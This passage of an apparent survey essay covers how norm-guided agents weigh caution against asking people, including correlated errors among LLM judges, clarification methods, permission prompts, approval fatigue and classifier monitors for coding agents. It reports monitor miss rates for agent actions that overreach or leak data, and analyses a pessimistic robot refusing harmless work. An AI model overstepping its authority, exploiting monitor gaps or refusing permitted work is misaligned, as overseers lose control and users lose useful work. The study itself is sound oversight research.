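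The model multiplies the difference between two answers' rewards by a reliability factor, which depends on the annotator's age, education and other characteristics. Annotators with a high factor nearly always pick the answer with the higher reward, those with a factor of zero pick at random, and those with a negative factor tend to pick the one with the lower reward.

In the test, the system chose among 20 to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, and a separate reward model scored its choices. Pessimism raised the scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, which covered four versions of best-of-n, each with five numbers of answers. The gains were small, from 0.7% to 2.2% in the basic version. Pessimism did not stop overoptimization, since scores in the basic version fell by about 17% with or without it as the number of answers rose from 40 to 128.

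Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected loss from choosing an answer worse than the best available. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is now the number of comparisons in the training data, so four times as much data halves it. The bound depends on how well the data cover the best answers, so a robot would mainly need judgments about the actions it ought to choose. However, the result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and this assumption would fail at a vigil if the model ignored mourning.

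The model also assigns one correct reward for everyone and treats differences between people as differences in reliability. If a guest minded noise more than most people do, the model would treat that guest as a less reliable judge rather than as someone with different preferences. With enough data, the interval would become very narrow even for a scene that divides people evenly.

### The cost of pessimism

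A pessimistic agent avoids some harmless actions only because they are unfamiliar. Suppose the household robot could water the plants while guests are present, a situation that was rare in its norm models' training data. The models' scores for this action are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.13. Nobody is available to ask, so under the losses given earlier, the robot refuses if the combined score is above 0.09.

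| Rule | Combined score | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.04 | Water the plants |
| Mean + 1 standard deviation | 0.086 | Water the plants |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 0.131 | Refuse |
| Highest score | 0.13 | Refuse |

If watering breaks a norm 4% of the time, its expected loss is 4, compared with 9.6 for refusing, so the two cautious rules add 5.6 to the expected loss. If the fifth model is right instead, refusing reduces the expected loss by 4.3, from 13 to 8.7. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the fifth model is right is more than about 57%.

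A larger penalty weight prevents more violations, but the robot also does less useful work. The actions it avoids are mostly unfamiliar ones, because the ensemble members disagree about them. This avoidance can perpetuate itself, because a robot that never waters the plants gets neither complaints nor approval, so its norm models remain uncertain unless it can ask someone.

The reward-model experiments provide little evidence of how much this caution would reduce an agent's usefulness. Coste and colleagues warn that the lowest-score rule can reduce performance, although in their reinforcement-learning tests both pessimistic rules matched or beat a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues, by contrast, found the lowest score inferior. But the systems in both studies always returned an answer, so neither study could count harmless actions that an agent refused. A designer of a norm-guided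 agent could use labelled scenes to count the violations prevented and the harmless actions refused at each penalty weight.

### Correlated errors among language models

An ensemble can also combine language models from different companies, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

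A standard formula translates this overlap into an effective number of independent judges. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

However many judges the panel has, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.39, for example, the limit is about 2.6.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to panels of language models. The judges in Kohli's study decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Those in the study by Hossain and colleagues chose the better of two answers.

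| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open-weight models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open-weight ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

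The three leading models in the third row were right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a separate set of safety-related answers, their error correlation was 0.60. Their majority vote was right on 68.0% of these answers, below their individual average of 71%. The mixed panel of 11 reached 71.3%, even though its members were less accurate on average. On the general data, the three leading models' vote was more accurate than the mixed panel's (93.3% against 91.5%), so a higher effective number doesn't guarantee a more accurate vote.

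Hossain and colleagues also found that a second training seed adds little. Two judges that differed only in their seed had error correlations of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11. This is further evidence against relying on ensembles that vary only the fine-tuning seed.

Kohli's results suggest how an agent would fare if it acted when its judges agreed and asked a human when they didn't. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on about 29 of those. Their majority vote was wrong on 280 items overall. Asking about every disagreement would have caught about 90% of the panel's errors, but the agent would have had to ask about 68% of the items. Unanimity was also much weaker evidence than it would have been from nine independent judges with the same accuracy, who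 would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

Some of these "errors" may reflect human disagreement. Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 people as the right answer, so if all nine models sided with a minority of 45, that counted as nine shared errors. But such disagreement doesn't explain most of the overlap. Nine independent judges would have been right on about 94% of the items, compared with the panel's 72%, and sorting the items into three groups by how much people disagreed explained only 6.8% of that gap.

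A similar caution applies to forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events had an average correlation of 0.77. People's errors typically have a correlation of only 0.1–0.3, even though sensible human forecasters are also all wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

A majority vote can also discard a correct minority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions. The best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. So some model had the right answer in about nine out of ten cases where the vote failed.

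Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which errors the judges share before relying on their votes. For a household robot, the examples would have to include rare scenes such as vigils.

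## Experiments on asking people

When every model in an ensemble makes the same mistake, the agent needs outside information, which a person may have. The household robot could ask for a missing fact ("What are the guests doing?") and still make the decision itself, which Lin and colleagues call clarification. It could also hand the judgment to the person ("May I vacuum?"), which they call deferral.

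Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to its silent guests holding a vigil or concentrating on a card game. Learning which is true would move its norm model's score for vacuuming to 0.98 or 0.02. With the losses used earlier, asking what the guests are doing has an expected loss of 3.1, compared with 5 for refusing without asking. Letting a passer-by who is right 98% of the time decide would have the same expected loss as asking the factual question, but the factual question helps only if the norm model correctly judges vacuuming during a vigil. In the room with the two old friends, a factual question would add 2 to the loss and change nothing, so the robot has to ask for a decision instead.

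Few experiments on asking have concerned norms, and most used simulated people or judgments that the researchers had collected in advance.

### KnowNo: asking what an instruction means

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system for robots that receive unclear instructions. Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. Conformal prediction then narrows the list. Unless exactly one option remains, the robot asks a person to choose, and the person stops the robot if the right option is missing.

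Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated robot arm that moved bowls and blocks. The instructions were vague about the object ("receptacle" for a bowl), the number ("a few blocks") or the position ("next to the green bowl"). The target success rate was 85%, and KnowNo stayed closer to it overall than the other methods did.

They then used real robots for two tasks. In one, an arm sorted three toy foods to suit a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit but disliked doughnuts and sweets, and the language model was given only some of these preferences. In the other, a mobile robot ran errands in an office kitchen. One instruction mentioned an apple and a bottle of water, added that "it" was rotten, and told the robot to throw it away.

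| Task | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Completed without any help | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 38% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Kitchen errands | 85% | 87% | 76% | 51% | 67% of trials |

The guarantee covers the plan but not its execution, so the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks. Asking greatly improved both robots' results, but a person had to be available nearly all the time. A simpler method, which added options starting with the most probable until their total probability passed a threshold, needed even more help to produce equally good plans. It asked for help at 72% of steps in the sorting task and in 81% of the kitchen trials.

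The sorting robot asked so often partly because the 75% target applied to the whole task. Each calibration example was a complete sequence of steps, and KnowNo recorded the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step in the sequence. One hard step therefore lowers the threshold for every step, so more options pass it and the robot asks more questions.

A weaker model also leads to more questions. Ren and colleagues replaced the language model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the last two options on the list. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the system would have asked a person in 86% of the kitchen trials.

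They also tried a kind of ensemble, running the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counting how often it chose each option. This worked well at some settings, but in some scenarios none of the 20 runs chose the right option. That option then had a probability of zero, and asking more often could not correct the mistake.

All these results depend on the person answering correctly. If people had picked a wrong option in 10% of the kitchen trials where the robot asked, the share of correct plans would have fallen from 87% to about 81%, below the target.

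KnowNo's questions are mostly about what the speaker meant, which the speaker knows. The microwave example is partly an exception, because one of the bowls is metal and would be dangerous to microwave whichever bowl the speaker meant. The food preferences are closer to a social norm, but they were the fixed preferences of one simulated person. A robot that asks several guests may get a different answer from each.

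### GRACE: asking when people are likely to disagree

*GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a test of asking people about social norms. It used the living-room scenes collected by Tjomsland and colleagues and an extended set with three types of robot. The system first predicts whether people would disagree about a scene. If it predicts agreement, it uses a language model's ratings of the robot's possible actions. If it predicts disagreement, it combines those ratings with a person's explanation, such as "there is a child next to the robot".

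To train the first stage, the researchers calculated how much people's ratings of each action varied within a scene and sorted the scenes into agreed and disputed groups. They trained classifiers to predict a scene's group from features such as the number of people and whether music was playing. The results below are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on the two groups, so guessing scores 0.50.

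| | Original scenes | Extended scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of raters per scene | 14.73 | 3.08 |
| Best classifier | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| People asked to predict disagreement | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The averages in the paper imply that about a third of the extended scenes were in the disputed group. Suppose a robot meets 300 disputed scenes and 600 agreed ones, and its classifier labels 56% of each group correctly. If the robot asks whenever the classifier labels a scene disputed, it asks about 168 of the disputed scenes and 264 of the agreed ones, so 61% of its questions concern scenes where people agree. If it chose scenes at random, 67% would.

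Disagreement may still be predictable despite the low scores. With three raters, chance largely determines whether a scene looks disputed. If ratings are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated variance is 100% of the true variance with three ratings and 38% with 15. Combining several actions reduces this noise, but even a perfect predictor of real disagreement would fail to match many of the labels. Doğan and colleagues also suspect that the small number of raters explains the worse result on the extended scenes.

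The label also covers a whole scene, while a robot needs a judgment about a particular action. People might agree that the robot may start a conversation but disagree about whether it may vacuum.

The second stage worked better. GPT-4o-mini sorted the explanations into seven categories, including safety, crowding, and whether people were busy, and a neural network used these to correct the language model's ratings. On the five-point scale, the typical error was about 1.08 with explanations and about 1.22 when a similar network corrected the ratings without them. When GPT-4o produced the ratings, the explanations raised the correlation with people's actual ratings from 0.47 to 0.57.

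However, the explanation apparently came from the same person whose ratings the network was predicting. During training, the network received an explanation and had to reproduce it along with the ratings paired with it. Someone who complains that the robot is too close has already revealed much about their ratings. Ozbey and colleagues achieved a similar reduction by accounting for who gave the ratings. The experiment therefore supports asking the host about the host's own preferences, but it does not show that a passer-by's explanation would help predict what the host thinks.

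If the only question is whether the robot should vacuum, the host could answer yes or no. An explanation is more useful when it also applies to other actions, and here one person's reasons improved the predictions for nine actions taken together.

Doğan and colleagues did not test the two stages as one system. They measured the benefit of explanations across all scenes with a usable explanation, not just those the classifier would have selected. It is also unclear why a robot should use the language model's uncorrected ratings in agreed scenes. GPT-4o's typical error in those scenes was 1.28. The correction without explanations, which needs no human help, had an error of 1.21 across agreed and disputed scenes, though on a slightly different selection of ratings. No robot used GRACE around people, which the researchers left to future work.

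### A café robot that waits for a clearer signal

A robot can also look for more evidence without asking anyone directly. For *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) drove a wheeled rubbish bin around a university café by remote control for five days. The operator deliberately approached people who were busy or talking as well as those who seemed interested. The researchers then built a system to decide whether the robot should approach a person, leave, or "keep probing", and tested it on recordings of 30 encounters.

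A small detector detects when someone glances at the robot or the robot comes within 1.2 metres of them. A vision-language model then analyses the video clip five times, inferring each time whether the person wants to interact. The system measures doubt as one minus the share of the most common answer. With five runs and two possible answers, the doubt can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.4. If the doubt exceeds a threshold, the robot keeps probing.

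An expert reviewed the system's choices in 108 clips that began with a glance and judged 80 right. In 22 of the clips, the robot kept probing because the five runs disagreed. The expert considered this appropriate in only 10 of them, because the person had given a clear signal in the other 12. In the remaining 86 clips, the system was right in 70, or 81%. The system therefore did worse when the runs disagreed, but this doesn't show that continuing to probe caused the mistakes, because the majority choice of the five runs was not reported.

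The researchers also had the model check contradictions between its five answers against the video. This reduced the number of uncertain clips from 22 to 11, and the expert approved of probing in five of those. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 79 of 108 clips.

"Keep probing" is cautious only in that the robot doesn't commit itself. It keeps moving in the person's general direction to see how they react. This probably does little harm in a café, and Bu and colleagues noticed that people repeated a dismissive look if the robot missed the first one. At a vigil, rolling toward the mourners to collect more evidence could itself be the violation.

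The recordings also can't show how people would have reacted to the system's own choices. If the operator approached someone whom the system would have left alone, the clip doesn't show what that person would have done without the approach. The reviewer had helped label the original data, and one expert's judgment is a weak standard for cases that the researchers say can be interpreted in several ways.

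### Choosing which question to ask

An agent that can ask only a few questions should choose informative ones, which is called active learning. Suppose a robot wants to find out how the host weighs a clean floor against undisturbed guests. It could ask whether a spotless floor is worth interrupting two conversations, because either answer would rule out many possible weightings. It would learn little by asking whether the host prefers a clean floor and undisturbed guests to a dirty floor and annoyed ones.

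*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on agents in small grid worlds. In one, the agent has 50 moves to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, and it can break vases by stepping on them. It learns one reward function from demonstrations of helping and another from demonstrations of cleaning. It then learns to weigh these against each other and against deliveries by asking which of two examples of its behaviour is better. The method chooses pairs for which either answer would rule out many weightings.

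The answers came from a program with a fixed preference, such as three deliveries for every person helped and every tile cleaned. When the method chose its questions actively, the agent's behaviour moved closer to the preferred mix as the number of questions grew. When it chose them at random, 50 questions led to a worse match than 25. Replacing 10% of the answers with random ones sharply increased the mismatch, but even with 30% random answers, active questions did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers. (A random choice between two examples is right half the time, so only about 15% of the answers were actually wrong.)

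The agent also needed far fewer questions when it learned from demonstrations. In a second grid world, the agent had to rescue six people and use a fire extinguisher. With 25 questions, MORAL's agent rescued 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 time steps at the extinguisher. An agent that learned only from comparisons used 1,000 questions, rescued 5.62 people on average and spent about 12 time steps there.

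This reliance on demonstrations limits what the agent can learn from answers. When Peschl and colleagues gave answers that always favoured breaking more vases, the agent still learned to break fewer, because both demonstrators had avoided vases and the answers could only change the balance between the two reward functions. This protects the agent from a malicious answerer, but it also means that if a robot's demonstrations never included mourning, questions of this kind could not teach it to respect a vigil.

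In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) found active learning less reliable. They simulated people answering up to 50 moral comparisons, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, and compared two active learning methods with asking random questions. One method uses a Bayesian model of the person's preferences. The other asks about the pair of cases closest to the boundary between its predicted answers.

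| Simulated person | Active questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| Has fixed values but answers inconsistently, especially when two cases are nearly equal | The Bayesian method still does better |
| Weighs the features differently from one question to the next | About the same, unless the variation is small |
| Changes values after 20 or 30 questions | The Bayesian method often recovers with five features, but with ten both methods are often no better than random, or worse |
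| Uses rules or information missing from the method's model | Little or no advantage when the mismatch is large |

The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Peschl and colleagues tested only the kind of error in the table's first row, where some answers are wrong but the values behind them stay fixed. Their agent had just three weights to learn, and its model of the person was nearly right. (It assumed a weighted sum of rewards, while the simulated person compared ratios.)

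Active learning has trouble when values change because it uses earlier answers to choose later questions. Suppose a robot has learned from months of answers that its host doesn't mind noise, so it stops asking about it. If the host then has a baby, the robot may not ask about noise again soon, while one that chooses questions at random will.

The comparison in *MORAL* may also have made active learning look better than it is. Both the actively chosen and the random questions showed examples of the agent's current behaviour, which tends to become less varied as it learns. Peschl and colleagues suspect that this is why asking additional random questions did not help. Keswani and colleagues drew their random questions from a fixed range of cases, which makes random choice a stronger baseline.

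Real people probably show several of these problems at once. Keswani and colleagues cite a study by Boestler and colleagues (2024), in which people answered 60 kidney comparisons a day over ten sessions. On certain repeated comparisons, participants departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time, apparently more often when they found the choice difficult. For many participants, the weights that best explained their answers also changed considerably between sessions.

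Informative questions are often difficult, so a robot that asks them may get less consistent answers. In the simulations, the method that looked for cases near the boundary lost its advantage when answers became very noisy. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight and allowing for interactions between features. These remedies require a designer to know roughly what is wrong with the answers, and a robot that can ask only a few questions may not collect enough data to show this.

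### When language-model agents should ask

An agent built on a language model could ask for help whenever it reports low confidence. Experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest that low reported confidence is often a poor trigger. At each step, their agents estimated the probability that the whole task would succeed. Two models did simulated household chores in at most 50 steps, and two answered questions by searching for information in at most six. The table compares the average estimate at a given step with the share of runs that succeeded, counting only runs still going at that step.

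| Model and task | Runs that succeeded | Error in early estimates | Error in late estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, chores | 51% | 12 points too low | 42 points too high |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chores | 32% | 30 points too high | 83 points too high |
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | 10 points too low | 29 points too high |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | 25 points too high | 61 points too high |

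The last figure rests on only 13 estimates. Runs that are still going near the limit are mostly failing ones, and the models did not lower their estimates enough to account for this. In the chores, the step number alone therefore predicted failure better than Qwen's or Llama's estimates did. It ranked a step from a successful run above one from a failed run 76–77% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen's estimates and 29% for Llama's. Llama was on average more confident in the runs that failed, so an agent that used its estimates to decide when to ask would have done worse than one that asked at random. Gemini's estimates were much too high, but they ranked runs better than the step number did.

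Asking late may also be useless. In household runs that contained an error, the first error came about 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. The models' average confidence in that action was about 85%. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent got back to needing as few steps as it had before the error. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed, because recovering had used too many steps. The agent would have had to ask before the error, when it reported little doubt. The agents in these experiments could not ask anyone, so the results cover what would trigger a question but don't measure how much an answer would help.

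Experiments on coding agents have provided more direct evidence. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) removed details from the instructions in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. It tested a multi-agent system in which one part looked for missing information and another wrote the code. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for an ordinary single agent, and came much closer to the performance of agents that had the full instructions. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

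Agents can respond very differently to the same vague request. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, a user asks for a program to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about less relevant details first and took three turns to reach the sorting order. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and sorted the items by ID in ascending order. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests whether agents notice unclear instructions, ask useful questions and use the answers. It warns that assumptions like CodeLlama-70B's can also create safety risks when an agent misuses its tools.

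Newer work suggests that letting the model decide whether to ask still isn't enough. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that *Ask or Assume?* and plain prompting often miss necessary questions. Its own method looks for questions whose answers would change what a program does. With a limit of five questions, this method achieved the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones for agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trains agents by rewarding questions that reduce their uncertainty about what the user wants.

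These methods are mostly for finding missing facts, including facts about the user's intentions. In the tests by Edwards and Schuster, the original instructions contained the missing details, so a correct answer existed. Lin and colleagues point out that the agent has to consult a source that can supply the missing information. Searching documents can't reveal what a user meant, and asking users about things they don't know wastes questions.

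An agent that has all the facts may still face a judgment about norms. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to publish a log file, and the agent finds email addresses in it. It could ask whether the addresses are real or test data. If they are test data, the agent can publish the file. If they belong to customers, the agent still has to find out whether publishing them is acceptable, and the user who gave the instruction may not be the right person to decide.

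## Observation of deployed agents and of the people who answer them

Coding agents also provide most of the data on how deferral works in ordinary use. The largest source is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which until August 2026 asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Its questions are mostly about permission and risk, such as whether it may delete a file, and only sometimes about social norms. Most of the figures come from the companies that sell the agents.

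### How often agents ask and users approve

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from checking each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

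These figures can't show that experience caused the change, because there was no comparison group. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction.

The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped by itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13% and to get approval for an action in 11%. It therefore seems to have some sense of when it is unsure, though Anthropic warns that it may be asking at the wrong moments. In 32% of interruptions by users, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which gives a rough idea of the questions the agent failed to ask. A language model sorted all these reasons, and privacy rules prevented the researchers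 from reading the sessions to check.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. A careful reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, but someone may reject a harmless plan simply because they prefer another approach. By mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

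### Classifiers that replace the user

In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with "auto mode", in which a classifier checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user.

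Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an early version of the classifier. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives similar figures for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but doesn't give sample sizes.

| Agent | Test cases | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real actions from use inside Anthropic | 0.4% | |
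| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | | 5.7% |
| Codex | Real actions that users had approved | 0.9% | |
| Codex | Artificial actions that went beyond what the user wanted | | 9.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The classifier's first stage alone missed only 6.6% of these harmful actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags and removes nearly all the false alarms, but it lets more harmful actions through.

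In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user's consent covered the action. These misses are the closest the data come to social norms, because how far someone's permission extends is partly a social question. The false-alarm rate for Codex is calculated as if every action that users approved were harmless, but people sometimes approve harmful ones.

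These classifiers leave people very few questions to answer. In an illustrative snapshot of Codex's use inside OpenAI, about 7% of actions would have needed a user's approval under the old system, while 0.03% ended in a question with the classifier. However, BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test of Claude Code's auto mode on 253 actions from deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the others.

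### Why more questions can lead to worse answers

People who answer many similar questions tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

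Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk. Still, they refused just six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which suggests that people this inattentive would add little as a second check.

People describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approve by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they pay closer attention when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain extra privileges.

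Some approval prompts don't give users enough information to make a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

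Evidence from outside the companies supports the same conclusion. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents proposed in public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. But the agents may have improved, which Yu and colleagues did not measure directly. They interpret the drop in comments as a sign of declining scrutiny, although better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

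If people pay less attention as questions increase, they can catch fewer violations under a larger query budget. Suppose the household robot makes 1,000 decisions in a month, 40 of which would break a norm, and asks the host about the riskiest ones first. The host notices nearly every violation when there are few questions, but the share noticed falls by one percentage point for every five questions that month, to a minimum of 20%.

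| Questions | Violations among them | Share the host notices | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| 100 | 26 | 80% | 20.8 |
| 200 | 32 | 60% | 19.2 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 20% | 8 |

When the budget rises from 100 to 200 questions, the host sees six more violations and catches 3.6 of them. But the host also catches only 60% of the other 26, down from 80%, and so misses 5.2 more of those. When asked about everything, the host catches fewer than half as many violations as when asked 50 questions.

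The penalty for asking a question should include the drop in the host's attention. At 100 questions, one more lowers that attention by 0.2 percentage points, so the host misses an extra 0.052 violations on average. If each missed violation carries a loss of 100, this adds 5.2 to the expected loss, compared with 2 for the interruption itself.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found a similar rise and fall in a simulation with 125 actions by coding agents. Language models playing personas stood in for human reviewers, and the paper leaves it to future work to measure how quickly real people tire.

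However, asking people fewer questions does not always make them stricter. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to approve or reject every action. A second group was asked about only 10 actions selected by a model, including all seven that overreached. The first group approved 40% of the overreaching actions and the second approved 46%. Eighteen prompts in about two minutes may have been too few to tire the first group.

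A designer can also reduce the number of questions put to people by choosing an agent that is better at recognising its own mistakes. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 past cases that each involved answering a question about a patient's medical record. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a reliability of 76%, a person had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, presumably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its errors.

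*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. For questions about norms, the planted errors would have to be clear violations, not ambiguous cases.

### How people respond when a system abstains

*Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) tested whether users lose trust in a system that often admits doubt. In the study, 108 people had to decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. Software suggested the correct label for 20 clear phrases. For 10 ambiguous ones, such as a wish for good quality whatever the brand, it suggested the correct label to one group, the wrong label to another and no label to the third.

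| Suggestion on ambiguous phrases | Participants' accuracy on them | Rating of the software (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76% | 6.00 |
| None | 69% | 5.89 |
| Wrong | 42% | 5.75 |

The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the software's performance, competence or trustworthiness. With about 36 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference. The software also abstained only on phrases that people were unsure about, and abstaining on easy phrases might have lowered its ratings.

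Wrong suggestions lowered participants' accuracy much more than correct ones raised it. If the same accuracies held for a system that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, abstaining would lead to better answers whenever more than about 21% of its suggestions on ambiguous phrases were wrong. About half of the participants who received suggestions said the suggestions had not influenced them.

This matters for how an agent words its questions. If the household robot asks, "Vacuuming seems fine here. May I start?", the host may adopt the robot's guess. The robot can explain why it is unsure without proposing an answer, for instance by mentioning the candles and the silence.

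### Whose answer counts

An agent can learn what one user wants from that user's reply, but it can't infer a general norm from it. Among Yan's participants who were asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it read private messages and 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. An agent that took one person's approval of the post as a general rule would be wrong for about four in five of this group.

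Yan also distinguishes what a task authorises from what the user prefers. For example, booking a requested ride to the airport is part of the task, but the user may still want the assistant to ask first. Other people's interests are a separate consideration, because private messages also concern the people who wrote them.

The case for asking the user is strongest when the consequences affect only the user. A panel would have voted against the travel post, which would have been wrong for the one person in five who wanted it. Even then, an agent shouldn't read too much into repeated approvals, which Salerno and colleagues warn may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference.

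A policy set in advance avoids this problem, because people can write it when they are not tired or in a hurry. It can also protect people who aren't there to object. Anthropic's auto mode includes a few fixed prohibitions, for example on sending secrets to outsiders, and organisations can add their own.

Ordinary users seem reluctant to commit themselves in this way. A third group in Yan's study, with 35 people, chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This group stopped 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed each action individually. The assistant had asked about 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and the participants had approved them.

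The categories partly explain this, because a ban on deleting things would also have blocked deletions that the task required. But even for private information, where "never" would have blocked nothing useful, 23 of the 35 chose "ask". We can't tell from the study why people who had written rules approved more when asked. A written policy also has gaps. For example, few households would think to write a rule about vigils before holding a vigil.

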